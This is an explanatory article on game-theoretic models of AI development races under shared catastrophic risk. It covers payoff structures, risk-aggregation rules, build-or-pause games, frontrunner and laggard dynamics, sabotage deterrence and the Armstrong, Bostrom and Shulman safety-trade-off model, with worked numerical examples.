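# Safety dilemmas under shared catastrophic risk: what game-theoretic models of AI races predict

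## How a shared catastrophe enters the payoffs of a game

In a race under shared catastrophic risk, several developers, states or AI agents each choose between a slower, safer course (restraint) and a faster, riskier one (racing). A failure by any one of them can destroy what all of them stood to gain. Researchers study such races with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. To build a model, they must specify how bad the catastrophe is for each player and how the players' choices combine to determine the probability that it happens.

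Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built an early model of this kind in *Racing to the Precipice* because they expected the first true AI to be so powerful that each team would want to finish first, even if it had to skimp on precautions. Heads of AI companies have since described their own position similarly. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too (cited in Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*).

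### Players, payoffs and equilibria

A game consists of players, their possible actions, and a payoff for each player under every combination of actions. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), for example, two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated programme without knowing the other's choice. The country that reaches AGI first receives a different payoff from the other. When chance affects the outcome, players compare expected payoffs, which are calculated by multiplying each possible payoff by its probability and adding the results. An 80% chance of 15 and a 20% chance of nothing has an expected payoff of 12.

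A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but care more about sitting together. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium. A game can thus have several equilibria, each of which would hold once reached.

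Four payoffs fully describe a game between two identical players who each choose between two actions. By convention, R is the payoff when both hold back, T is the payoff for racing against a player who holds back, S is the payoff for holding back against a racer, and P is the payoff when both race. The ranking of these payoffs determines which type of game it is.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Equilibria |
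|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Mutual racing only |
| Stag hunt | R > T ≥ P > S | Mutual restraint and mutual racing |
| Harmony game | R > T and S > P | Mutual restraint only |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Mutual racing only, and both players prefer it |

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, takes its first examples from nuclear weapons. Suppose that building them costs 1, and that a country which alone has them can take 2 from its rival. A country then gets 1 if only it builds (T), 0 if neither builds (R), −1 if both build (P) and −2 if only its rival builds (S). This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better to build regardless of what the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had built. Using the weapons is a stag hunt if a first strike weakens the enemy's retaliation without preventing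 it. The post's payoffs for this case are 0 when both refrain, −2 for striking first, −4 when both strike and −5 for being struck while refraining. Neither country wants to strike if the other is going to refrain, but a country that expects an attack does better to strike as well.

In a Deadlock, both players do better when both race than when both develop safely, so there is no dilemma to solve. The single-round payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) form a Deadlock (2.4, 2, 1 and 0.6), and only risk that accumulates over many rounds can make mutual racing the worse outcome.

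A stag hunt has two equilibria, and the players could reach either. One common way to judge which is more likely is risk dominance, which favors the action with the higher average payoff for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to do either. In the nuclear example, refraining averages −2.5 and striking averages −3, so mutual restraint is risk-dominant. If the payoff for being struck while refraining were −8 instead of −5, refraining would average −4 and mutual striking would become risk-dominant, even though both countries would still prefer peace to mutual striking just as much.

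### Two ways to price the catastrophe

Let p be the probability of catastrophe and v what a player receives if none occurs. One method counts catastrophe as zero, so the player's expected payoff is (1 − p)v, the survival-weighted payoff. Fudenberg and Koh use this form in *Racing to Ruin*, where a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Armstrong and colleagues assign every team a payoff of 1 for success and 0 for disaster, which implies, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) observes, that disaster affects all teams equally.

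The other method subtracts a loss D if the catastrophe happens, which gives (1 − p)v − pD. Roussel and colleagues set the value of a safe win at 1 and the loss from an uncontrolled system at C. A winner whose system is safe with probability s therefore has an expected payoff of s − (1 − s)C. They assume s = 0.85 for a state that races, so its expected payoff from winning is 0.70 when C is 1 and falls to zero when C reaches about 5.7.

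The two forms look like different attitudes to disaster, but they are the same formula with the zero in a different place:

(1 − p)v − pD = (1 − p)(v + D) − D

The last term is the same whatever the player does, so it cannot affect the choice. The remaining term is the probability of survival multiplied by v + D, the difference in payoff between surviving and the catastrophe.

Suppose restraint yields 10 for certain, while racing yields 15 but brings a 20% chance of catastrophe. If catastrophe is worth zero, racing has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 15 = 12 and beats restraint. If catastrophe is a loss of 30, the subtracting form, which deducts the expected loss, gives racing 12 − 0.2 × 30 = 6, and restraint wins. The player is indifferent at a loss of 10. The multiplying form, which multiplies the payoff by the chance of survival, gives the same result for a loss of 30 if we first add 30 to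 every payoff so that catastrophe is worth zero. Restraint is then worth 40 and racing 0.8 × 45 = 36, and subtracting the 30 again gives the earlier 10 and 6.

A model with survival-weighted payoffs therefore includes an assumption about how bad the catastrophe is. If v stands for profit alone, the modeller has assumed that catastrophe is no worse for the firm than earning nothing. Doubling every payoff would not change the player's choice, but adding the same positive amount to every surviving outcome makes the player more careful, because the proportional gain from racing shrinks (from 50% to 12.5% in the example) while racing still reduces the chance of survival by a fifth. Fudenberg and Koh point to a parallel in the economics of the value of life, where the level of wellbeing relative to death determines how much risk of dying a person will accept for higher consumption.

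Suppose that holding back leaves the probability of catastrophe at p₀ and racing raises it to p₁. In the subtracting form, the loss D enters the comparison between the two actions only as (p₁ − p₀)D. If a player's own action doesn't change the probability, D has no effect on that player's choice, however large it is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) relies on this kind of cancellation, in which the loss from failure appears in every player's payoff but drops out of the conditions that determine the equilibrium.

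### From separate choices to one probability

A model's risk rule turns all the players' choices into a single probability of catastrophe, and so determines how much one player's action changes that probability. Suppose k players race, and each would cause a catastrophe with probability q if it raced alone.

If only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe is q, regardless of the number of competitors. Armstrong et al. and Roussel et al. both use this rule because they assume that the first system to arrive ends the race and that only its safety matters.

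Everyone survives only if every racer's project turns out well. If each of k racers' projects independently has probability q of causing a catastrophe, the overall probability of catastrophe is 1 − (1 − q)^k.

If each of k racers adds a risk q, the total risk is kq. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, starts from this rule in a game about whether to let AI systems design their own successors. He adds up expected damage, which has no upper limit. As a probability, kq makes sense only while it stays below 1, and if q is 20%, it reaches 1 with five racers.

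Finally, the risk may depend only on the most advanced system, whoever owns it. A developer that is behind then adds no risk until it overtakes the leader. Fudenberg and Koh use this rule in *Racing to Ruin* and again in a second model, from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026).

With q at 20%, the rules compare as follows.

| Risk rule | One racer | Two racers | Added by the second |
|---|---|---|---|
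| Winner's risk only, lone racer sure to win | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Independent risks | 20% | 36% | 16 points |
| Added risks | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| Most advanced system, racers level | 20% | 20% | 0 |

The top row changes if a careful player can still beat a racer. If each won half the time, a lone racer would create only a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a second racer would raise it to 20%.

All of these rules concern shared risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) instead models a race in which a company's unsafe choices build up a private risk of a setback that hits only that company.

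The rule matters most to a player who expects the other to race. Return to the example, and suppose that restraint still yields 10 and racing 15 in the absence of catastrophe, whatever the rival does. The four expected payoffs are then:

| | Loss of 5, independent risks | Loss of 30, independent risks | Loss of 30, most advanced system |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, race alone | 11 | 6 | 6 |
| R, both hold back | 10 | 10 | 10 |
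| P, both race | 7.8 | −1.2 | 6 |
| S, hold back alone | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Harmony game | Stag hunt |

Under independent risks, a large enough loss turns the prisoner's dilemma into a harmony game, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. When the most advanced system determines the shared risk, racing remains an equilibrium however large the loss, because a rival who races has already created the danger, and racing then yields a payoff 4 higher than holding back. A larger loss can still shift the balance between the two equilibria. At a loss of 30, racing and restraint each have an average payoff of 6 against a rival who is equally likely to race or hold back, and above 30 restraint becomes risk-dominant.

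*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* models only the risk from the winner's system, and its model yields a harmony game only when catastrophe is certain. In a comment below the post, its author notes that if a loser's system could also cause a catastrophe, the result would be a harmony game at every probability of catastrophe above some threshold.

### Catastrophe spread over time

A single probability suits a game that the players play once. In models where development takes months or years, the danger comes as a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the accumulated hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is

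p = 1 − e^(−H)

The formula comes from dividing the period into very short steps. The chance of surviving the whole period is the product of the chances of surviving each step, and that product approaches e^(−H) as the steps shrink. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a hazard of 1% a month for a year, which makes H 0.12 and the probability of catastrophe about 11%. The probability is slightly less than 12% because a catastrophe can happen only once. The gap between H and the probability widens as H grows. A 75% probability corresponds to an H of about 1.39, and halving that H lowers the probability to 50%, not 37.5%.

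When several developers each create a hazard, modellers can add the hazards, which is equivalent to treating the risks as independent. A 20% chance of catastrophe corresponds to an accumulated hazard of 0.223. Two such hazards add up to 0.446, which corresponds to a 36% chance. Gan adds competing labs' hazards in this way and multiplies each lab's final payoff by e^(−H), where H is the total hazard, so his payoffs are survival-weighted too.

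Hazard also reduces the value of future profits, as impatience does. If a firm earns a steady profit and discounts the future at 0.25% a month, a permanent hazard of 1% a month raises its effective discount rate to 1.25% a month and cuts the value of its future profits to a fifth of what it would otherwise be.

Modellers disagree about where the hazard comes from, which affects what a pause can achieve. Gan separates state hazard, the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, from step hazard, the danger of training a stronger one. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger comes only from development, so it ends when the firms stop developing. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, it depends on how far the leading system exceeds a steadily rising safety threshold, and Fudenberg and Koh let the danger continue during a pause until the threshold catches up.

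### What a weight on safety can mean

Models of AI races often contain a parameter that one could loosely describe as how much the players care about safety. It is a different parameter from one model to the next:

- The size of the loss relative to the prize, as in the C of Roussel and colleagues. It works through the difference a player's own action makes to the probability.
- The probability of catastrophe itself, as q or as a hazard rate. Conitzer merges it with the size of the loss, so that his expected damage of 3/4 could mean a 75% chance of losing 1 or a 7.5% chance of losing 10.
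- How bad a rival's success is. Armstrong and colleagues call this enmity, e, and give a team 1 − e when another team succeeds. At e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- The share of the harm that a player counts. In a race of N labs, Gan has each lab count only one Nth of the hazard its speed adds. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms count their lost profits and nothing else, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also took losses to society into account.
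- A weight written into an agent's reward. Where the players are software, an experimenter can subtract a chosen multiple of the risk from what the agent earns, or describe such a goal in its instructions. How far the agent then acts on it is something the experiment has to find out.

Some of these convert into one another. In the example above, a player who counts only a third of a loss of 30 behaves as if the loss were 10, the point at which it is indifferent between racing and restraint. The loss C and enmity are also linked. Roussel and colleagues give a state 1 − W when its rival wins safely, where W is the winner's advantage. Shifting and rescaling their payoffs so that catastrophe is worth 0 and a safe win is worth 1 makes the rival's safe win worth 1 − W/(1 + C), which is an enmity of W/(1 + C).

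When W is 1, a C of 1 corresponds to an enmity of 0.5, and a C of 9 to an enmity of 0.1. By this conversion, the 2013 model already covered cases where C is above 1, as races between teams with little enmity, although Roussel and colleagues present these cases as a departure from that model.

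## Two developers who each build or pause

The smallest model of an AI race has two developers, each of which either builds a superintelligent system or pauses. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* analyses this game in reply to people who think no pause could hold. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that an arms-control agreement on superintelligence would be extremely unstable because the incentive to race for a decisive advantage is too great. The commentator Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that deterrence cannot work unless the probability of catastrophe is well above 50%. He pointed out that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but for those who fear superintelligence, building it is the same as firing it. A country that pauses would have nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly built a system that worked.

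### The four payoffs and the crossover

Let W be the prize, L the payoff of losing to a rival whose system works as intended, D the loss from catastrophe, and q the probability that the winner's system causes one. If both developers pause, nothing happens and each gets 0, so W, L and D are all gains and losses relative to a world without superintelligence. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. Only the winner's system matters. The payoffs are:

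- Both pause: R = 0
- Build while the rival pauses: T = (1 − q)W − qD
- Pause while the rival builds: S = (1 − q)L − qD
- Both build: P = (1 − q)(W + L)/2 − qD

If the rival pauses, building pays when T is above zero, which means when q is below

q* = W/(W + D)

If the rival builds, the gain from building too is P − S = (1 − q)(W − L)/2. This is positive whenever winning is better than losing and catastrophe is not certain, so building is then always the best reply to building. The best reply to pausing is to build when q is below q* and to pause when q is above it. If losing is as bad as winning is good, as assumed in the post, the game is a prisoner's dilemma below q* and a stag hunt above it.

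Suppose that W is 10, L is −10 and D is 90. The crossover is then 10/100, or 10%.

| | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| T, build alone | 5 | −10 |
| R, both pause | 0 | 0 |
| P, both build | −4.5 | −18 |
| S, pause alone | −14 | −26 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

At 20%, a developer would rather have no superintelligence than be the only one building it. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, also argues, without the algebra, that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish player.

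The crossover depends only on the ratio of D to W. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, a pause can be an equilibrium once q passes 1%. Ash's figure of 50% is right only if D and W are equal. The post's author considers a ratio of 9 conservative and 99 plausible, because catastrophe would mean a complete loss of human control and probably extinction. He notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more, which is high enough for a pause to be an equilibrium at a ratio of 9.

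A commenter on the post objects that W could equal or exceed D. A leader who otherwise expects to age and die might live almost forever by winning. Such a leader also has less to lose, since D measures how much worse catastrophe is than a future without superintelligence. Two people who agree about q can therefore disagree about which game they are in.

L does not appear in q*, so fear of losing cannot turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can affect the game when q is low. If losing carried no penalty (L = 0), each developer would rather both build than both pause whenever q was below 5/95, or 5.3%, and the game would be a Deadlock.

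### Why the loss cancels against a rival who builds

Both P and S contain the term −qD, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. Once the rival is building, someone will finish first, and whoever does will lose control of its system with probability q. Pausing therefore changes who wins but not the probability of catastrophe.

If D were 9,000 instead of 90, the gain from building against a builder at q = 20% would still be 8, but building against a developer that pauses would yield −1,792 instead of −10. A larger loss therefore gives developers a strong reason not to start a race, but it doesn't give them a reason to leave one.

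The cancellation is exact only if the two systems are equally dangerous. If a developer believes that its own system would cause a catastrophe with probability q₁ and its rival's with probability q₂, its gain from building against a builder is

½[(1 − q₁)W − (1 − q₂)L + (q₂ − q₁)D]

A developer that thinks its own risk is 5% and its rival's is 20% gains 15.5 by building, and the gain increases with the shared loss, D. If it puts its own risk at 40% and its rival's at 20%, it loses 2 by building and does better to pause. When each developer believes it is the more careful one, a larger D gives both a stronger incentive to build.

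### How sure a developer must be of its rival

Above the crossover, a developer should pause only if it thinks the other is likely enough to pause too. With the payoffs above, that probability must exceed 90% when q is 11%, 63% when q is 15%, and 44% when q is 20%. Greater danger therefore helps once the game is a stag hunt, because each developer can pause with less confidence that the other will.

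Mutual pausing becomes risk-dominant when the required confidence falls below one half. For L = −W, this happens at

q = 2W/(2W + D)

which is 20/110, or about 18%. Between 10% and 18%, a developer with no idea what its rival will do does better to build, although both would prefer to pause. At 15%, for example, building averages −9.25 and pausing −11. At 20% the order has reversed, with −14 for building and −13 for pausing.

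If the payoff from losing, L, were −30 instead of −10, the crossover would stay at 10%, but mutual pausing would become risk-dominant only at 25%. Ash's fear of a rival that builds in secret is therefore a good reason to want proof that the rival has paused, but it does not make a pause impossible. The post similarly concludes that once each side is sure the other will comply, a treaty strictly speaking needs no enforcement, and that the hard part is verification and assurance.

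### When a losing project can also cause the catastrophe

So far the loser's system has been harmless. The post's author assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one. Suppose instead that both projects are dangerous, with independent risks of q each. Only the payoff for mutual building changes:

P = (1 − q)²(W + L)/2 − [1 − (1 − q)²]D

With L = −W, building is now the best reply to building only when qD is less than W, or equivalently when q is below W/D. In the example, this threshold is 10/90, or about 11%.

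| Probability q | Winner's risk only | Independent risks |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10% to 11.1% | Stag hunt | Stag hunt |
| Above 11.1% | Stag hunt | Harmony game |

At q = 20%, a second builder adds 16 percentage points of risk, which lowers its expected payoff by 14.4. Its chance of winning adds only 8, so it does better to stay out even when its rival is building. The stag hunt shrinks to a range of q about one percentage point wide. This range is narrow whenever D is much larger than W, because its limits, W/(W + D) and W/D, are then almost equal.

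Conitzer finds the same contrast in his game about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. At an October 2026 event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, he heard the decision to start this process called a prisoner's dilemma, and heard others disagree. In his game, starting the process is worth 1 to the developer that starts it and 0 to the other, and each process does expected damage r to both developers. If the damage from two processes adds up, the payoffs are as follows.

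| | r = 1/4 | r = 3/4 | r = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, start alone | 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/2 |
| R, neither starts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P, both start | 1/2 | −1/2 | −2 |
| S, only the other starts | −1/4 | −3/4 | −3/2 |
| Game | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Harmony game |

Building changes a developer's payoff by 1 − r, whatever the other developer does. The game is therefore Deadlock when r is below 1/2, a prisoner's dilemma when r is between 1/2 and 1, and a harmony game when r is above 1. It is never a stag hunt.

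Conitzer then assumes the opposite extreme, in which such processes either always end in disaster or never do, so a second one adds no danger. At r = 3/2, a developer gets −1/2 if it starts the process, whether or not the other does, and −3/2 if only the other does, which makes the game a stag hunt. Below r = 1, this version is a deadlock and never a prisoner's dilemma, because both developers can get the full benefit and neither is harmed by the other's success.

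Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between these extremes. Suppose the second process adds a fraction *a* of the first one's damage. If one developer has started, the other does best to start too only while *ar* is below 1. If *a* is one half, the game is a stag hunt for *r* between 1 and 2 and a harmony game for *r* above 2. If the second process adds any damage, a large enough *r* removes mutual racing as an equilibrium.

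Conitzer illustrates how strange the racing equilibrium of his stag hunt is with two people who rent adjoining apartments in a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles. If the house is flammable, a single candle will burn all of it down, so neither tenant would light one if they lived there alone. But if one tenant already burns candles, the other gains nothing by going without. Not lighting candles seems the obvious default, and Conitzer's best explanation for why both might light them is habit. The tenants used to burn tiny candles that gave off little heat, and now the shops sell only large ones. AI developers may likewise keep racing because they raced when their systems were less dangerous. If so, a rise in q past the crossover would make a pause possible but would not cause one.

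### When holding back still leaves a chance of winning

In the model of Abraham and colleagues, two countries each choose whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate, so holding back means going more slowly rather than stopping. One country always finishes first and receives A, while the other receives B. Countries that choose the same pace are equally likely to finish first. If only one accelerates, the slower country finishes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both bear an expected cost c, whichever finishes first.

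Accelerating against a country at the baseline pace raises the chance of receiving A instead of B from 0.5 to 1 − x. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c

If the inequality is reversed, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the left side is 16, so a cost of 10 gives a prisoner's dilemma and a cost of 20 gives what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the payoff order of a stag hunt. When the rival accelerates, a country bears the full cost whether or not it accelerates too, so the cost doesn't affect its choice.

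A country gives up less by holding back here than in the build-or-pause game, because it keeps an even chance of the prize if its rival also holds back. The left side can never exceed half of A − B, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium whenever the shared loss is greater than that, no matter how much acceleration increases a country's speed.

Abraham and colleagues suggest an extension in which two accelerating countries might create more danger than one. If the second country to accelerate adds a further cost k, it gains by accelerating only if k is below (0.5 − x)(A − B). In the example, racing is no longer an equilibrium once k exceeds 16, and the game becomes a harmony game if c also exceeds 16.

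In a repeated version of the game, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, in which case the countries collect interim returns from ordinary progress in AI. If a single round is a prisoner's dilemma and the number of rounds is fixed and known, both countries accelerate in every round. With no known end, a "grim trigger" strategy can sustain restraint. Both countries keep to the baseline pace until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently.

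The example with c = 10 is a prisoner's dilemma when the countries choose only once. Suppose that in a round without AGI, each country gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone gets 5.

| Chance of AGI per round | Keep restraint | Accelerate first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.0 | 72.3 |
| 50% | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| 70% | 61.3 | 63.0 |

A country that breaks the agreement improves its odds of winning for only one round, because its rival accelerates from the next round on. It incurs the cost c no matter when AGI arrives. If AGI is likely to arrive immediately, the better odds in that one round outweigh c.

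Restraint lasts here because each country reacts to the other. If both had to commit to one pace until AGI arrived, a country that accelerated alone would earn higher returns in the interim, so at a 10% chance per round, accelerating would be the better choice unless c exceeded 34. But a country can react only to what it can detect, so Abraham and colleagues stress verification. Firms that can adjust their speed continuously have additional ways to restrain each other.

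### The case that acceleration is the only equilibrium

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that universal acceleration is the only Nash equilibrium of AI development. He describes a "structural tragedy" with five conditions: (1) several actors decide independently; (2) each chooses between restraint and acceleration, which means pursuing an advantage that harms the others; (3) acceleration is better for each actor whatever the others do (dominance); (4) everyone prefers universal restraint to universal acceleration; and (5) nobody can enforce an agreement. According to his theorem, when the first two conditions hold, all actors accelerate and remain stuck there if and only if the other three also hold.

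The theorem assumes most of what is in dispute, which is that accelerating is each actor's best choice whatever the others do. Given that assumption, it follows immediately that universal acceleration is the only equilibrium, but it takes an argument to show that the assumption holds for AI developers. Dasdan argues that a developer that accelerates while its competitors hold back gains a decisive advantage, and that one that holds back while they accelerate becomes obsolete. In the build-or-pause game with only the winner's risk, accelerating is the better choice against competitors who accelerate at every q below 1, but against competitors who hold back it is better only when q is below q*. Dasdan's argument for accelerating when competitors hold back counts the prize but omits the expected loss from catastrophe.

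Dasdan considers catastrophe when he defends a different condition, that even a likely winner would prefer universal restraint. He argues that the winner of a race would probably deploy an unsafe system, so the winner's expected utility is negative. If that is also true of a developer that races alone, T is below R, restraint is the best reply to restraint, and racing is not dominant. Dasdan acknowledges in his proof that universal restraint can then be an equilibrium. Racing could be dominant and winning a contested race could still have negative expected utility if a developer without competitors had time to be careful, so that its risk was much lower than in a contested race. With the payoffs used above, a lone builder's risk would have to stay below 10%.

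Dasdan also argues that the race would still be wasteful if developers discounted the catastrophe, because labs would duplicate research and bid up salaries. Building could then be the dominant strategy, but only because developers give the danger little weight, so persuading them to take it seriously could change the game.

One of Dasdan's own examples, the bank run, is a stag hunt. He lists it among his structural tragedies and writes that a depositor gains by withdrawing if others might withdraw, while everyone's money is safe if nobody panics. Withdrawing is then the best reply to a panic but not a dominant strategy.

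His evidence does not distinguish the two games either. He points out that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development produced no pause, but mutual racing is an equilibrium in both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma, so racing could continue in either. He also cites the war in Ukraine, where the two sides went from deploying dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. Deploying another drone does not risk destroying the side that deploys it, so the war is evidence about arms races without a shared catastrophe. Hassabis and Amodei support a pause by everyone, which is consistent with both games because players in both prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. The games differ in whether a developer would still hold back after its competitors had stopped.

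Dasdan's argument about enforcement is stronger. He notes that developers can train models covertly and copy their weights, the numbers that make up a model. If each developer must be 90% sure that its rival will pause before pausing itself, as in the example at q = 11%, poor verification can keep both racing even though a mutual pause is an equilibrium. Just above the crossover, the practical prediction is therefore much the same as his.

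### A frontrunner and a laggard

The games so far treat the two developers as equals. Roussel and colleagues give one state, the frontrunner, a lead of Δ over the other, the laggard. When both choose the same policy, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where σ is technological uncertainty. The larger σ is, the less the lead matters. A state that races against one that pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ and s is the probability that a racer's system is safe. With s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, this factor is about 4.5, so a racer beats an equally capable state that pauses about 82% of the time.

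A state that pauses can still win, and its system is then certain to be safe. This is why the loss from catastrophe, C, does not cancel against a racing rival as D did above: by pausing, a state reduces the chance that a dangerous system wins. Let w be the winner's advantage (written W by Roussel and colleagues) and m the probability that the other state wins when both choose the same policy. A state pauses opposite a rival that pauses if

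C ≥ w(1 − e^(−B))m/(1 − s) − 1

and opposite a rival that races if

C ≥ sw(e^B − 1)m/(1 − s) − 1

For w = 1, s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, these formulas give the following thresholds.

| Loss C above which a state pauses | No gap | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner, if the laggard pauses | 1.6 | 0.4 | Any C |
| Laggard, if the frontrunner pauses | 1.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Frontrunner, if the laggard races | 8.9 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
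| Laggard, if the frontrunner races | 8.9 | 13.4 | 16.4 |

Roussel and colleagues divide the outcomes into four "worlds". In Preemption, mutual racing is the only equilibrium. In Trust, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both equilibria, and in Safe Harmony only mutual pausing is. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. Two states with no gap between them are in Preemption when C is below 1.6, in Trust when it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony when it is higher. With a gap of 0.2, Trust does not occur, and the states are in Preemption when C is below 1.4, in Subversion when it is between 1.4 and 3.6, and in Safe Harmony when it is higher.

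A mutual pause requires the laggard's consent, and the further behind the laggard is, the greater the danger must be before it agrees. At C = 2, two evenly matched states could keep a pause. With a gap of 0.1 both would race, and with a gap of 0.2 only the laggard would. By Roussel and colleagues' formulas, Preemption covers the widest range of C at a gap of about 0.13, where it extends up to C = 3.1, although they describe it as the outcome when the two states are nearly even.

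A smaller winner's advantage or greater uncertainty makes pausing easier. For level states, reducing w to 0.7 lowers the two thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9, and doubling σ to 0.2 lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2.

A higher probability of catastrophe makes a mutual pause easier to keep but a mutual race harder to leave. In this model, a racer gains speed in proportion to the safety it gives up, so a state that stops alone falls further behind when the risk is higher. For level states with w = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds are 2.9 and 5.2 when a racer's risk is 5%, and 0.6 and 21.3 when it is 30%.

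The modelled pause may also be more attractive than a real moratorium, because two evenly matched states that both pause still end up with a safe superintelligence, and each has an even chance of owning it. In the build-or-pause game, where a pause produces no prize for anyone, a mutual pause is possible at a 15% risk only if the loss is at least 5.7 times the prize. In this model, the loss needs to be only 1.6 times the prize.

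Roussel and colleagues argue that states now see the loss as larger than they once did. They cite the 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the UK's AI safety summit that November, and the government safety institutes founded since. These are signs of growing concern, but C is the loss relative to the value of winning, so it may not have risen if states now value winning more too.

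### Sabotage

A developer that can attack its rival's project has an alternative to racing and pausing. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China and finds that cooperation yields the most economic growth but that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. Powerful new weapons, repeated play and the option of a preemptive strike all intensify the competition. Conditions for cooperation can appear when he adds existential risks that accumulate. In the build-or-pause game, sabotage makes D matter again when the rival builds, because an attack can reduce the danger. At q = 20%, building against a builder yields −18 and pausing yields −26. An attack that lowers the attacker's payoff by 2 and stops the rival half the time yields −15, and its advantage over building grows with D. A larger shared danger can therefore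 lead a developer to attack even where it would never lead that developer to pause. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose using the threat of sabotage as a deterrent, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. At q = 5%, where building alone is worth 5, sabotage that succeeds half the time would deter a builder only if a successful attack also inflicted a further loss of more than 5. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat is not credible because neither country can carry it out without using nuclear weapons.

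## Teams that trade safety for a better chance of winning

The developers in the last section either race or hold back, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model each team chooses how careful to be, on a scale from no precautions to complete safety. They released it as a technical report in 2013 and published it in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016, and several later models build on it.

### How the race works

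Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins the race. The winner's system succeeds with probability s and causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own system succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 after a catastrophe, where e is the level of enmity between teams.

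The larger µ is, the more capability matters compared with corner-cutting. Abandoning all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 0.5, that is more than enough for the weakest possible team to overtake the strongest, but if µ is 10, it closes only a tenth of the gap between them. Only differences in score matter, so nothing would change if every team became more capable by the same amount.

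### When no team knows its own strength

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All teams then face the same decision, so there is an equilibrium in which they all choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. To find it, consider a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε:

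1. The team overtakes any rival that was ahead by less than ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, however many teams there are.
2. Winning is worth s and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es. The expected gain from the cut is therefore εes/µ.
3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its system is now less safe. The expected cost is ε/n.
4. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so es/µ = 1/n, which gives

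s = µ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses full safety. With two teams, µ = 1.5 and enmity e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the probability of catastrophe is 25%. If e is 0.5 instead, the formula gives 1.5, so both teams choose full safety and there is no risk of catastrophe.

Under the conversion given earlier, a worse catastrophe means lower enmity, so it makes a team more careful. Unlike in the build-or-pause game, this holds even when rivals cut corners on safety, because the team can always make its own system safer.

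### What knowledge does to the risk

Now suppose each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. Stronger teams have higher scores in equilibrium, so with two teams, a team wins with probability x/µ. A weak team loses little by skimping on safety, because it seldom wins and so seldom faces the consequences of its own unsafe system.

The gain from a cut comes from overtaking rivals that are slightly stronger. If safety rises by s′ for each extra unit of capability, scores rise by only 1 − s′, and a cut of ε is enough to overtake rivals that are up to ε/(1 − s′) stronger. Gain and cost balance when es/(1 − s′) = x, which gives s = x/(1 + e). With n teams, the result is

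s = x/(1 + e(n − 1))

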